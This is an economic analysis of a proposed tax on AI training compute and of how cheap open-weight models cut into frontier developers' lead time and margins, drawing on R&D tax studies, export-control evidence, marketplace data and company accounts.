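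Growth in the number of chips reduces this effect. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the same square root to model the period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms the top experts in every field. Halving the share of compute spent on capability research lengthens that period only from 18 months to 22.1. By the same formula, a 56 per cent cut would lengthen it to about 23 months. The delay is small because compute doubles every six months in the model, so a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. Both calculations assume the square root, and their results depend heavily on it.

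The other omission is rivals. Suppose n developers compete for a prize worth V, such as a dominant share of the market, and each one's chance of winning is its own performance, C^a, divided by everyone's total. When no developer can gain by changing its plans, each one chooses

C = a × V × (n − 1) ÷ [n² × p × (1 + t)]

A 50 per cent tax now cuts compute by a third, whatever a is. The developers care about being ahead of each other, and none falls behind if all train smaller models. They spend the same as before, but a third of it goes to the government. The cut delays them by less than three months if efficiency grows sixfold a year.

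It is hard to say how much racing matters in practice. In Gan's model, three rivals each put half their compute into capability research, but they would put in only a third of 1 per cent if arriving early did nothing to help them win. Two rivals each put in 11 per cent, and four put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows. These numbers aren't strong evidence for racing, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that three rivals would choose half. The model does show that impatience and each developer's neglect of the danger to others could together explain only about a tenth of the incentive needed to make them put in that much. It has no price for compute, so it can't directly show how a tax would change the race.

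### Whether dearer compute makes models safer

A tax tightens a developer's budget, so the developer may spend less on making its model safe as well as on training it. This matters to anyone who wants the tax for safety reasons.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this in a contest much like the one above. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

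performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

odds of safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B are constants. Odds of 9 mean a 90% chance that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how effectively compute improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. The winner gets the prize only if there is no disaster, and a disaster harms everyone.

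For identical developers, a higher price of compute makes disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α ÷ β

or, put differently, if θ × β is greater than α. To see why, let a developer halve both kinds of compute. The loss of safety work multiplies its odds of safety by 2^−α, while the loss of performance multiplies them by 2^(θβ), because a weaker model is easier to control. Dearer compute helps when the second effect is larger. In other words, performance has to grow faster with spending than safety can keep up with.

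If α = β = 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose the odds against disaster start at 9 to 1, a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and a tax cuts both kinds of compute by 56 per cent. If θ is 2, the tax raises the odds to 13.5 to 1 and lowers the chance of disaster to about 7 per cent. If θ is 0.5, it lowers the odds to 7.3 to 1 and raises the chance of disaster to 12 per cent.

Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ. They cite a 2022 finding that language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as well as models trained to be helpful, which would count in favour of cheap compute. But harmless answers from a chatbot are weak evidence about a system that can break into a power grid. The tax looks better to people who expect control to get much harder as models improve, since they are in effect assuming a high θ. Exempting safety research should also help, because the tax would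 then raise only the cost of improving performance, although auditors would have to distinguish safety research from performance work.

The model also gives a reason to worry about taxes that rise steeply with size. Such a tax falls most heavily on the leader, so it acts somewhat like a subsidy to its rivals. When θ is high and one developer is better at turning compute into performance, subsidising that developer does less harm than giving the same subsidy to a weaker one, because close rivals cut corners on safety. When θ is very high, it is best to subsidise neither. When θ is low, narrowing the gap between developers can make everyone safer.

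These results have limits that matter for a tax. The economists solved their economic model by computer for many chosen values, but didn't prove that the results hold in general. The prize is fixed, so no developer values a better AI model for its own sake. Developers also can't enter or leave the contest, so the economic model can't be used to study a tax that causes one of them to give up.

### What companies did when research became dearer

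Economists have often measured how R&D responds to tax changes. They usually report an elasticity, the percentage change in R&D when its after-tax cost rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of compute is −2 in the choice model above, with a = 0.5, and −1 in the race.

A recent American tax change is useful evidence because it raised the cost of research, while most other studies look at tax breaks. Until 2022, companies could deduct all their research spending from taxable profit at once, but from that year they had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. In *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025) compared firms whose financial year ended in December, which the rule hit first, with firms whose year ended between September and November. They weighted the firms to make the two groups alike.

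The average firm in the study spends $304 million on R&D. Spreading the deduction over time lowers the present value of the firm's tax saving from $63.8 million to $53.0 million. This raises the after-tax cost of its R&D from $240.2 million to $251.0 million, or by 4.5 per cent. R&D fell by 4.5 per cent on average, so its elasticity with respect to after-tax cost is about −1. Among the most research-intensive firms, R&D fell by 11.6 per cent, for an elasticity of about −2.6.

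Both figures may overstate the response to cost alone. The first year's tax saving dropped from $63.8 million to $6.4 million, so a firm short of cash could have cut research just because it had less money that year. But many companies expected Congress to repeal the rule and hadn't planned for it, which would make the measured response too small. When Cowx and colleagues counted only firms that disclosed an effect on their taxes, the estimate stayed the same size but was no longer statistically significant. Congress restored immediate deduction in July 2025, according to the US National Science Foundation's guide *Section 174 updates*, so the long-run response will stay unknown.

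British evidence shows larger effects. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023), in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, used a change in the size limit for a more generous tax relief to compare firms just inside the limit with firms just outside it. Their estimates rule out an increase in patenting of less than 2 per cent for a 1 per cent fall in the cost of R&D, and the effects lasted up to seven years. An earlier version, *Do tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (2016), estimates the elasticity of R&D spending itself at about 2.6 in absolute value. But the largest elasticities come from the companies least like Google. The firms in the British study are smaller, and the effect comes from those that struggle to raise money. A VoxEU column on R&D tax incentives also reports stronger effects among firms that do less research.

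### Taxes on inventors and their employers

Income taxes take part of what an invention earns. In *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues (2021) followed American inventors through patents filed since 1920 and matched them to the taxes of the state where they lived. A state might raise taxes because its economy is changing, and that change could itself affect patenting. So they also compared inventors in different tax brackets within the same state and year, and used changes in federal tax, which no single state controls.

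A 1 per cent fall in the share of income that companies keep after tax reduces a state's patents by 1.3 to 2.8 per cent. The same fall for personal income reduces them by 0.8 to 1.8 per cent. The response of an individual working for a company is much smaller, at 0.49 per cent for corporate tax, because most of the state-level effect comes from inventors moving to other states. The average quality of patents, measured by citations, hardly changes.

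The 0.49 figure is the better guide to a tax that developers can't escape by moving, but it has to be converted into a response to a training tax. In the choice model, if a company could deduct none of its costs, a tax that cut what it kept by 1 per cent would reduce its output by a ÷ (1 − a) per cent. An elasticity of 0.49 therefore implies that a is about 0.33, in which case a 50 per cent training tax cuts compute by 45 per cent. The real a is probably higher, because companies can deduct much of their research spending, which weakens the effect of an income tax on the decision to invest.

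### Stopping just below a threshold

Most proposed rules exempt smaller training runs, and French labour law is a good test of how companies behave near such a threshold. A French firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and meet other obligations. Aghion and colleagues studied data on about 182,000 firms from 1994 to 2007 and found that the share of firms with patents rises steadily with size, then dips just below 50 employees.

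Larger firms may differ from smaller ones in other ways, so the economists also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports grew. Firms generally patented more, but those with 45 to 49 employees increased their patenting much less, presumably because growth would have taken them to the 50-employee threshold.

Aghion and colleagues fit a model to these patterns and calculate that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent. Most of that reduction comes from firms above the threshold each innovating a little less. Both estimates depend on the model much more than the dip does, since other reasonable methods put the implied tax anywhere from 1 to 5 per cent.

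A training tax could produce a far bigger dip. Suppose that a run above 10^26 FLOP owes a 50 per cent tax on all of its compute, including the part below the threshold, and that a is 0.5. Any developer that would have chosen between 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP then does best to stop at the threshold, because one more operation would trigger a tax on the whole run. Developers that would have chosen more still train with at least 2.5 × 10^26, which leaves a gap with no runs between the threshold and that level. If the tax applies only to operations above the threshold, the gap disappears, and only developers that would have chosen between 10^26 and 2.25 × 10^26 stop at the threshold.

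The French firms' patents show a similar gap. The rules reduced incremental patents but not radical ones, since a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants a gain large enough to justify it. A badly drawn threshold for AI training would likewise discourage small advances in capability but not large ones, which is a poor result for anyone who fears sudden jumps.

### Export controls as a tax on Chinese training

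US export controls on advanced chips to China are the closest thing to a real test on AI developers. The controls began in October 2022, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) records that the government closed loopholes in October 2023 and December 2024. They made computing power more expensive for Chinese developers and their access to it less certain, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

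There is good evidence that Chinese developers became more efficient. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, chips that Nvidia had adapted to comply with the first round of export controls. DeepSeek reports that it trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta reported more than ten times as much, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for Llama 3.1 405B, which it had released five months earlier and which V3 beat on most of DeepSeek's tests.

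It is unclear how much of the savings the controls caused. Ordinary progress, at sixfold a year, accounts for a factor of two over five months. Part of the rest comes from V3's design, which uses only some of its parameters on each token and saves money whether or not chips are scarce. With more chips, DeepSeek might have found the same savings, perhaps sooner.

There is much less evidence on how far Chinese developers reduced their training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10 to 20 per cent of China's AI computing power, and Chinese owners have reason to keep quiet about their machines, particularly if they use smuggled chips. Company accounts suggest that OpenAI spent roughly 23 to 35 times as much on research compute in 2024 as Z.ai and MiniMax each did in the following year or so. But the two Chinese companies are young and have far less money, so they would have trained less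 than OpenAI under any rules. Calculating an elasticity requires both the rise in price and the fall in training, and neither is public.

The rules also kept changing, which makes it harder to compare before and after. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a framework from January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers and, for the first time, put the parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control. The government withdrew it in May, before its main obligations took effect, and didn't replace it. A developer facing rules like these has good reason to stockpile chips while it can.

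Scarcity could speed up or slow down research into using chips more efficiently. Developers with fewer chips try harder to save them, but they also run fewer of the experiments that show how. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions how much algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments and whether blocking access to compute speeds it up. DeepSeek's success suggests that the incentive to save chips can be strong. It is weaker evidence about a tax on every developer, because DeepSeek could learn from American leaders that faced no such shortage, while leaders whose own chips became more expensive would have nobody further ahead to learn from.

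### From ordinary firms to frontier developers

None of these studies covers a handful of companies that each spend billions on computing. In 2022, the firms that had trouble raising money cut research most. Firms with negative operating cash flow cut it by 14 per cent, and those that Cowx and colleagues rate as most financially constrained, based on size and age, cut it by 26 per cent. Richer firms largely maintained their research and cut share buybacks and capital spending instead.

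Anthropic and OpenAI depend on investors, and if those investors won't cover the extra cost, the two could cut training as sharply as a small firm would. Google and Meta can pay the tax out of other profits. A uniform tax could therefore shift training towards the richest companies.

Spending on computing power is also easier to cut than ordinary research spending. Half or more of a typical R&D budget pays scientists and engineers, and a company that lays them off loses what they know. It can switch chips to other work in an afternoon. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has historically exceeded capacity. Since most of that compute goes to research, a tax on training alone would give Anthropic a strong reason to move chips to serving customers. The company also warns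 that some hardware may not suit the switch.

Suppliers might absorb part of the tax. If weaker demand lowered chip rents by 10 per cent, a 50 per cent tax would raise the price a developer pays by only 35 per cent, and the cut in training at a = 0.5 would be 45 per cent instead of 56. The VoxEU column finds no sign that tax breaks for research in general push up researchers' wages, which suggests that prices don't move much. Chips could be different, because few companies design and make them.

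The table applies the range of elasticities to a 50 per cent tax on all training and research compute. The first row is a guess at how a cash-rich company might behave. The delays assume sixfold efficiency growth that the tax doesn't slow.

| Basis | Elasticity | Cut in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-rich company | −0.5 | 18% | 1.4 months |
| Race for a fixed prize, or the average firm in Cowx and colleagues | −1 | 33% | 2.7 months |
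| Choice model with a = 0.5 | −2 | 56% | 5.4 months |
| Research-intensive firms in Cowx and colleagues | −2.6 | 65% | 7.1 months |

The leading developers seem most likely to cut training by between a third and a half. Competition with each other limits the cut, but they can easily move their chips to other uses. This estimate is a judgement that extrapolates from evidence on a 4.5 per cent rise in cost to a rise ten times as large. If slower experiments also delay better algorithms, the delays will be longer than the table shows and will grow each year.

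Estimating the effect of a tax on final training runs alone requires less extrapolation. If those runs use a tenth of research compute, a 50 per cent tax on them raises the total cost of research compute by 5 per cent, close to the rise that American firms faced in 2022. The elasticities of −1 and −2.6 then imply that research compute falls by 5 to 12 per cent. Developers would probably make most of that cut in the final runs, by training a smaller model and spending more of their budget on untaxed experiments.

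## How cheap open models reduce the return on training

Any estimate of how much a tax would reduce training depends on an assumption about how much a better model earns. Open-weight models put those earnings at risk even without a tax, because they shorten the time a developer has to recover its spending.

This is the worry about commoditisation, the process by which rival models become near substitutes and prices fall towards the cost of running them. A rival reaches similar capability for less money, and buyers switch to it or threaten to. The original developer has to cut its price towards running cost, and the sooner the rival arrives, the sooner it has to do so. The next training run then promises a smaller return, so investors supply less money for it. In its simplest form:

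value of a run = monthly margin × lead time − training cost

Suppose the hypothetical $135 million run produces a model that earns a margin (revenue minus running cost) of $40 million a month. If the lead time, from the model's release to the arrival of a cheap near-equivalent, is 12 months, the run nets $345 million. It nets $25 million if the lead time is four months and loses $15 million if it is three.

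The formula overstates the lead a developer needs because it assumes the whole margin vanishes when the cheap model arrives, though many customers stay. But it also counts only the cost of the final run, which makes the required lead look too short. If the margin also had to cover nine times as much spending on other research computing, roughly OpenAI's ratio in 2024, the developer would need a lead of 34 months.

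### How long the lead lasts

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lead of closed models by counting the days from when a closed model on public sale first reached an open model's score on a general index to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out on 4 November 2026 and matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

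Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI averages the gap on its own general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses tests by the evaluation group METR, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured in hours of human work. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at hacking. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

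| What the comparison covers | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro on release | 64 days | Raschka |
| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General index, best American open model on 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
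| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The private benchmarks probably better reflect what paying customers notice, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on tests they chose, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. A lead of four to eight months therefore seems more realistic for demanding customers than Raschka's two.

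It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models take to match an era's first closed model halves with each new era. In the second era, DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, but GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, only about 30% less than DeepSeek's 8.5. Three eras are also very few data points. Raschka's figures show no steady trend, with lags on release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo in December 2026.

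The leading developers are also releasing models faster. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 213 days in the first. By 3 December, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer that keeps up this pace can nearly always sell capabilities that no downloadable model offers. The short lead time mainly means that it has to pay for more training runs to keep its margin.

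### How a follower catches up for less

In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 the previous August, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. At the prices of the hypothetical run, that computing would cost $13 million for Kimi K2.5 and $149 million for GPT-5.

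Ordinary algorithmic progress of sixfold a year would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.3 over those months. The estimates differ by a factor of 11, which leaves a factor of about five to explain. Part of that may be error in the GPT-5 estimate, and part may come from research that other developers had published.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may account for some of the rest. The follower sends the leading model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It gets the worked solutions without paying for the failed experiments behind them.

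Nobody has published a reliable measure of how much open developers rely on distillation. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that some people doubt the recent accusations of distillation, because of the timing and because the method may not work well enough, while others have found evidence for them. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, writes that if the accusations are true, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, points out that distillation still requires a strong model to start from, so it can't replace large training runs altogether.

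Anthropic wants targeted legal and commercial rules against distillation. Effective rules would lengthen the lead time, though perhaps not by much. Cloutier and colleagues think rivals identify and copy the leaders' key advances anyway. If leading developers trained less, followers who depend on distillation would also slow down, because they need a leader to learn from, and the leaders would regain some of the lost lead time.

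### Where the buyers went

The best public data on what buyers choose comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from dozens of companies through one account. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31 per cent at the start of December 2025 to 78 per cent in late November 2026.

This shift began before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. In the week of the release, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that five other Chinese open models already held the top five places by weekly tokens. In August, according to Mozilla, DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests, a measure on which Google had led for 51 weeks.

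Most of the switching is to cheap models that don't rival the frontier. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, a fast and very cheap model, first with 78 trillion tokens a week. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open model, had five trillion, about half as many as Claude Opus 5.5. Buyers seem to be leaving because a cheap model is good enough for summaries, data extraction and routine code, and it would be good enough even if the frontier were two years ahead. For this kind of work, a longer lead would bring back few customers.

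The leading developers have lost much less revenue than market share. OpenRouter reports that closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of its customers' spending. They handle only 22 per cent of the tokens, so they charge roughly ten times as much per token as open models do. Total paid spending on the platform grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November. Even if closed models had received all of the spending in January, their revenue would have grown about sixfold.

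One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' queries and leave the other 5 per cent to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says that cheap models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. If the queries left to the two companies each cost 50 times as much as those handled by open models, they would still bring in 72 per cent of the money.

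OpenRouter's customers are atypical in that they have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models, and they change often. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) records a week in November in which Chinese models' tokens fell by 6.7 per cent while the total rose by 8.2 per cent, reducing their share from 61 to 53 per cent.

Large companies probably switch more slowly. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months but that the cost of switching doesn't fade. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had 54 per cent of the corporate market for AI coding and was part of customers' testing and compliance systems. In a survey that Mozilla commissioned, open models reached production use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor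 deployment tools.

Closed models also keep an advantage on difficult office work. On a test of professional tasks, Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer its work about 63 per cent of the time. Some customers will pay a lot for this advantage, but it will be too small for others to notice.

### How far prices have fallen

The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid fell by 84 per cent in 2026, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives OpenRouter's own breakdown of the fall, with 28 per cent due to switching to cheaper open models and 33 per cent due to caching. Caching lets a model reuse text it has already processed at a discount. Software agents benefit most from it because they often reread the same files.

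The discount on an open model depends on how capable it is. Tunguz (2026), in *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, calculates that in July the median open model near the frontier cost only about 15 per cent less than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost 90 per cent less. Mozilla found that an open model scoring two points below Fable 5 on a general index cost 30 per cent as much. Alderson says hosted open models usually cost less than a tenth of the frontier price.

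Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a GPT-4-level model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or threefold a year. Many companies can host the same open model, and the number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 during the year. A host that didn't pay for the training has no reason to charge for it, so the price settles near the cost of running the model.

Alderson compares this to generic medicines. When a generic version appears, the original manufacturer cuts its price and relies on newer drugs that have no generic yet. In this comparison, a developer's lead time corresponds to a patent, but no law fixes its length and the developer doesn't know in advance how long it will last.

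On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3-fold to 4.6-fold, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in an open model's list price. Meanwhile, OpenAI cut the price of its newest model to attract business customers, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic leads the business market, so OpenAI may well have been responding to Anthropic rather than to open models.

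### What the leading developers earn

Anthropic's accounts so far show a rising return on training, whereas they should show a falling one if open models were destroying it. The figures for 2025 implied that Anthropic needed 27 months of margin to recover the cost of one year's research computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and that serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion spent on compute. That leaves a margin of at least $2.2 billion a month, enough to recover the cost of six months' research computing, about $5.9 billion, in less than three months.

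After its other costs, mainly staff, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, or 10 per cent of revenue. This figure excludes pay in shares and an enormous paper loss, most of which arose because notes that convert into Anthropic's shares had become more valuable. The profit is large for a company that recently lost money on every sale, but it would have disappeared if competition from open models had forced Anthropic to charge 10 per cent less for the same sales.

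The third quarter, when Kimi K3 came out, was worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent from the second quarter, when it had more than doubled. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.72. Mowshowitz mentions weak models, Fable's rules on retaining customers' data, a strong release from OpenAI and the season, but not open models. The adjusted margin was still 11 per cent.

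OpenAI is much further from recovering its costs. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company is still far from profitable. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Revenue grew faster, by about half, so the loss per dollar of sales fell from $1.50 to $1.09. The losses exclude $2.6 billion of pay in shares.

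Together the two companies had sales of about $18 billion in the second quarter and $27 billion in the third, when Kimi K3 was released. Kimi K3 may have lowered their prices, but it didn't stop their sales from growing by almost half.

### Why a shorter lead can raise investment

A developer deciding whether to train a new model compares what it would earn with that model to what it would earn without it. Cheap open models reduce both amounts. If they take away the income from the old model, the developer may have more reason to train a new one.

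*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and other economists, developed this idea. In their model, tougher competition pushes firms that are level with each other to innovate, because standing still becomes less profitable. It discourages firms that have fallen behind, because they will earn little even if they catch up. The first effect is stronger when competition is low and the second when it is high, so innovation rises and then falls as competition increases. The economists found this pattern in the patents of British companies between 1973 and 1994. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi repeated the test on American companies and found a mildly negative relationship instead.

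The same pattern appears if the developer in the earlier example already sells an older model with a margin of $30 million a month, and the new run would raise this to $40 million. In the last two rows, open models have already caught up with the older model.

| When open models match the new model | Margin over a year with the run | Margin without it | Gain from the run after its $135 million cost |
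|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $480 million | $360 million | −$15 million |
| After 6 months | $240 million | $0 | $105 million |
| After 3 months | $120 million | $0 | −$15 million |

Without competition, the developer keeps selling its old model. If a rival is six months behind, the developer has to train a new one, but if the rival is only three months behind, training is not worthwhile. The developer is much worse off with a rival six months behind than with no competition, even though it invests more.

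It is hard to say where the frontier developers are on this curve, but there are signs that they are still trying to escape competition. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI systems to improve themselves. The releases every 51 days are also consistent with this, although OpenAI and Anthropic would be racing each other even without open models. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, expects competition to speed up progress and gives the example of OpenAI halving its cost of inference, though research into cheaper serving isn't quite the same as investment in larger training runs.

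Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks leading closed models stay valuable because they keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "a state of perpetual catch-up". He still pays for the best model himself. His argument depends on there always being another valuable task within reach. Mozilla's comparison suggests that the range of tasks for which a closed model is worth paying extra can be narrow at any moment. Open and closed models both handle tasks of under eight hours, neither handles tasks of more than twelve, and closed models earn their premium on the tasks in between.

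### Who pays for open models

A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives away what it paid to train, so it needs to gain in some other way. Chip and cloud companies gain because models and computing are complements, which means people use them together. When models get cheaper, people buy more computing to run them, just as they buy more cars when petrol gets cheaper.

Nvidia has the clearest motive. It develops its own open models, called Nemotron. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst explains that Nvidia can offer them at low cost because it mainly wants to sell chips. If half of every extra dollar of chip sales were profit, a $135 million model would pay for itself by bringing in $270 million of sales. Artzi suggests that Nvidia also has a defensive motive, because when many companies train and run models, none of them is likely to become strong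 enough to design its own chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led a public letter in 2026 urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Microsoft, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz signed it. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* assumes they all expect open models to increase demand for what they sell or invest in. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amazon, which rents out computing, released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December.

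Companies that sell computing can keep paying for training even when the price of using a model has fallen to running cost, because their return doesn't come from the monthly margin in the lead-time formula. This fall in price could therefore shift some training to them from companies that sell models, and reduce total training by less than the formula suggests.

Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai have no chip business to support. They sell access to their own models, and open weights help them win users abroad. Artzi thinks Chinese industrial policy also pays for some of this work, though he admits outsiders can't tell how much the companies depend on the state.

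Lambert doubts that this can last. According to halfbuilt, a blog that summarises his argument, he thinks the companies releasing open models near the frontier do so at a loss and will have less reason to continue as training costs rise into the billions. He expects plenty of small specialised open models but fewer and fewer at the frontier, and proposes that companies that need them share the cost through a consortium. He calls the long-term path of open models a question of economics more than ability in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026).

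Some developers have already become less open. Alderson notes that Meta did not release the weights of its Muse Spark models, although it signed the letter, and that Alibaba offers some models only as a paid service. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires large commercial users to display the model's name. DeepSeek, by contrast, made its licence more permissive.

Recent releases don't yet fit Lambert's prediction. Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters), Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, all large models, appeared in the second half of 2026. But only a few companies pay to train models of this size, and if two or three of them stopped releasing weights, lead times could lengthen quickly. Alderson expects that the remaining developers could then raise prices a good deal.

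### Whether investors have pulled back

Soon after the release of Kimi K3, an Axios column warned that open models threatened the easy profits venture investors expected. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken more than 60 per cent of the money those investors committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026. The column also pointed to SpaceX, whose value depends partly on its AI business and whose shares had fallen 49 per cent from their peak. Its author admits raising the same alarm in early 2025, after DeepSeek's breakthrough. After that earlier warning, OpenAI and Anthropic released much stronger models and greatly increased their revenue.

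Spending on AI rose after the release of Kimi K3. This is better evidence of how investors reacted than the 60 per cent figure or Anthropic's $65 billion funding round, which closed in May, because both came before the release. Anthropic's compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third. OpenAI's revenue and losses imply that its operating costs, excluding pay in shares, rose from about $17 billion to $21 billion. Sales of AI chips have reached a record.

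Investors also seem willing to supply more money. In October, Tully reported that Anthropic expected to raise another $100 billion by listing its shares, at a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. The company hardly needs the money yet, since by Mowshowitz's count it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised.

Spending would fall slowly even if investors had lost confidence. Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing and can't cancel $441 billion (70 per cent) of that. It decided on most of this year's compute spending before Kimi K3 existed. A loss of confidence would appear first in new contracts and the terms of new funding, and it would affect OpenAI sooner than Anthropic because OpenAI's losses still exceed its revenue. In October OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier,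 which probably weakened their confidence.

So investment in frontier AI has grown, by at least 25% in a single quarter at both companies. Nobody has estimated how much faster it would have grown without open models, and the spending totals don't separate out training. If open models have already discouraged some training, it was most likely at companies that might have sold closed models a year behind the frontier. Those companies would have to compete with DeepSeek, which sells comparable models at close to running cost. Lambert counts only four substantial sellers of closed models, but many companies offering open ones.

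## What happens when a training tax meets cheap open models

A training tax raises the amount a developer must earn from a model to break even, and cheap open models shorten the time the developer has to earn it. No published study seems to analyse the two together, so the combined effects described here are mostly inferences from simple examples and from research on each one separately.

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the finished model earns a margin of $200 million a month until a cheap near-equivalent arrives. Then

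months of lead needed = training cost × (1 + tax rate) ÷ monthly margin

The developer breaks even after 5 months without a tax, and after 7.5 months with a 50 per cent tax.

| Lead time | Profit without the tax | Profit with a 50% tax | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −$200 million | −$700 million | No run either way |
| 6 months | $200 million | −$300 million | Run only without the tax |
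| 8 months | $600 million | $100 million | Run either way |
| 12 months | $1.4 billion | $900 million | Run either way |

The tax stops the training run only when the developer's lead over open models is between 5 and 7.5 months. With a shorter lead, the run is already unprofitable because of open models, and with a longer one, the developer pays the tax and trains anyway. The lead is probably 4 to 8 months for demanding customers, which covers the whole range, but this overlap is partly a coincidence because the cost and margin used to calculate the range are made up.

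Losing lead time works much like a tax. If open models cut a nine-month lead to six, the developer's total margin falls from $1.8 billion to $1.2 billion, or from 1.8 times the cost of the run to 1.2 times. A 50 per cent tax on a run with a nine-month lead also lowers the ratio to 1.2, but the money goes to the government, whereas customers get it when the lead shrinks.

### How quickly real models stop earning

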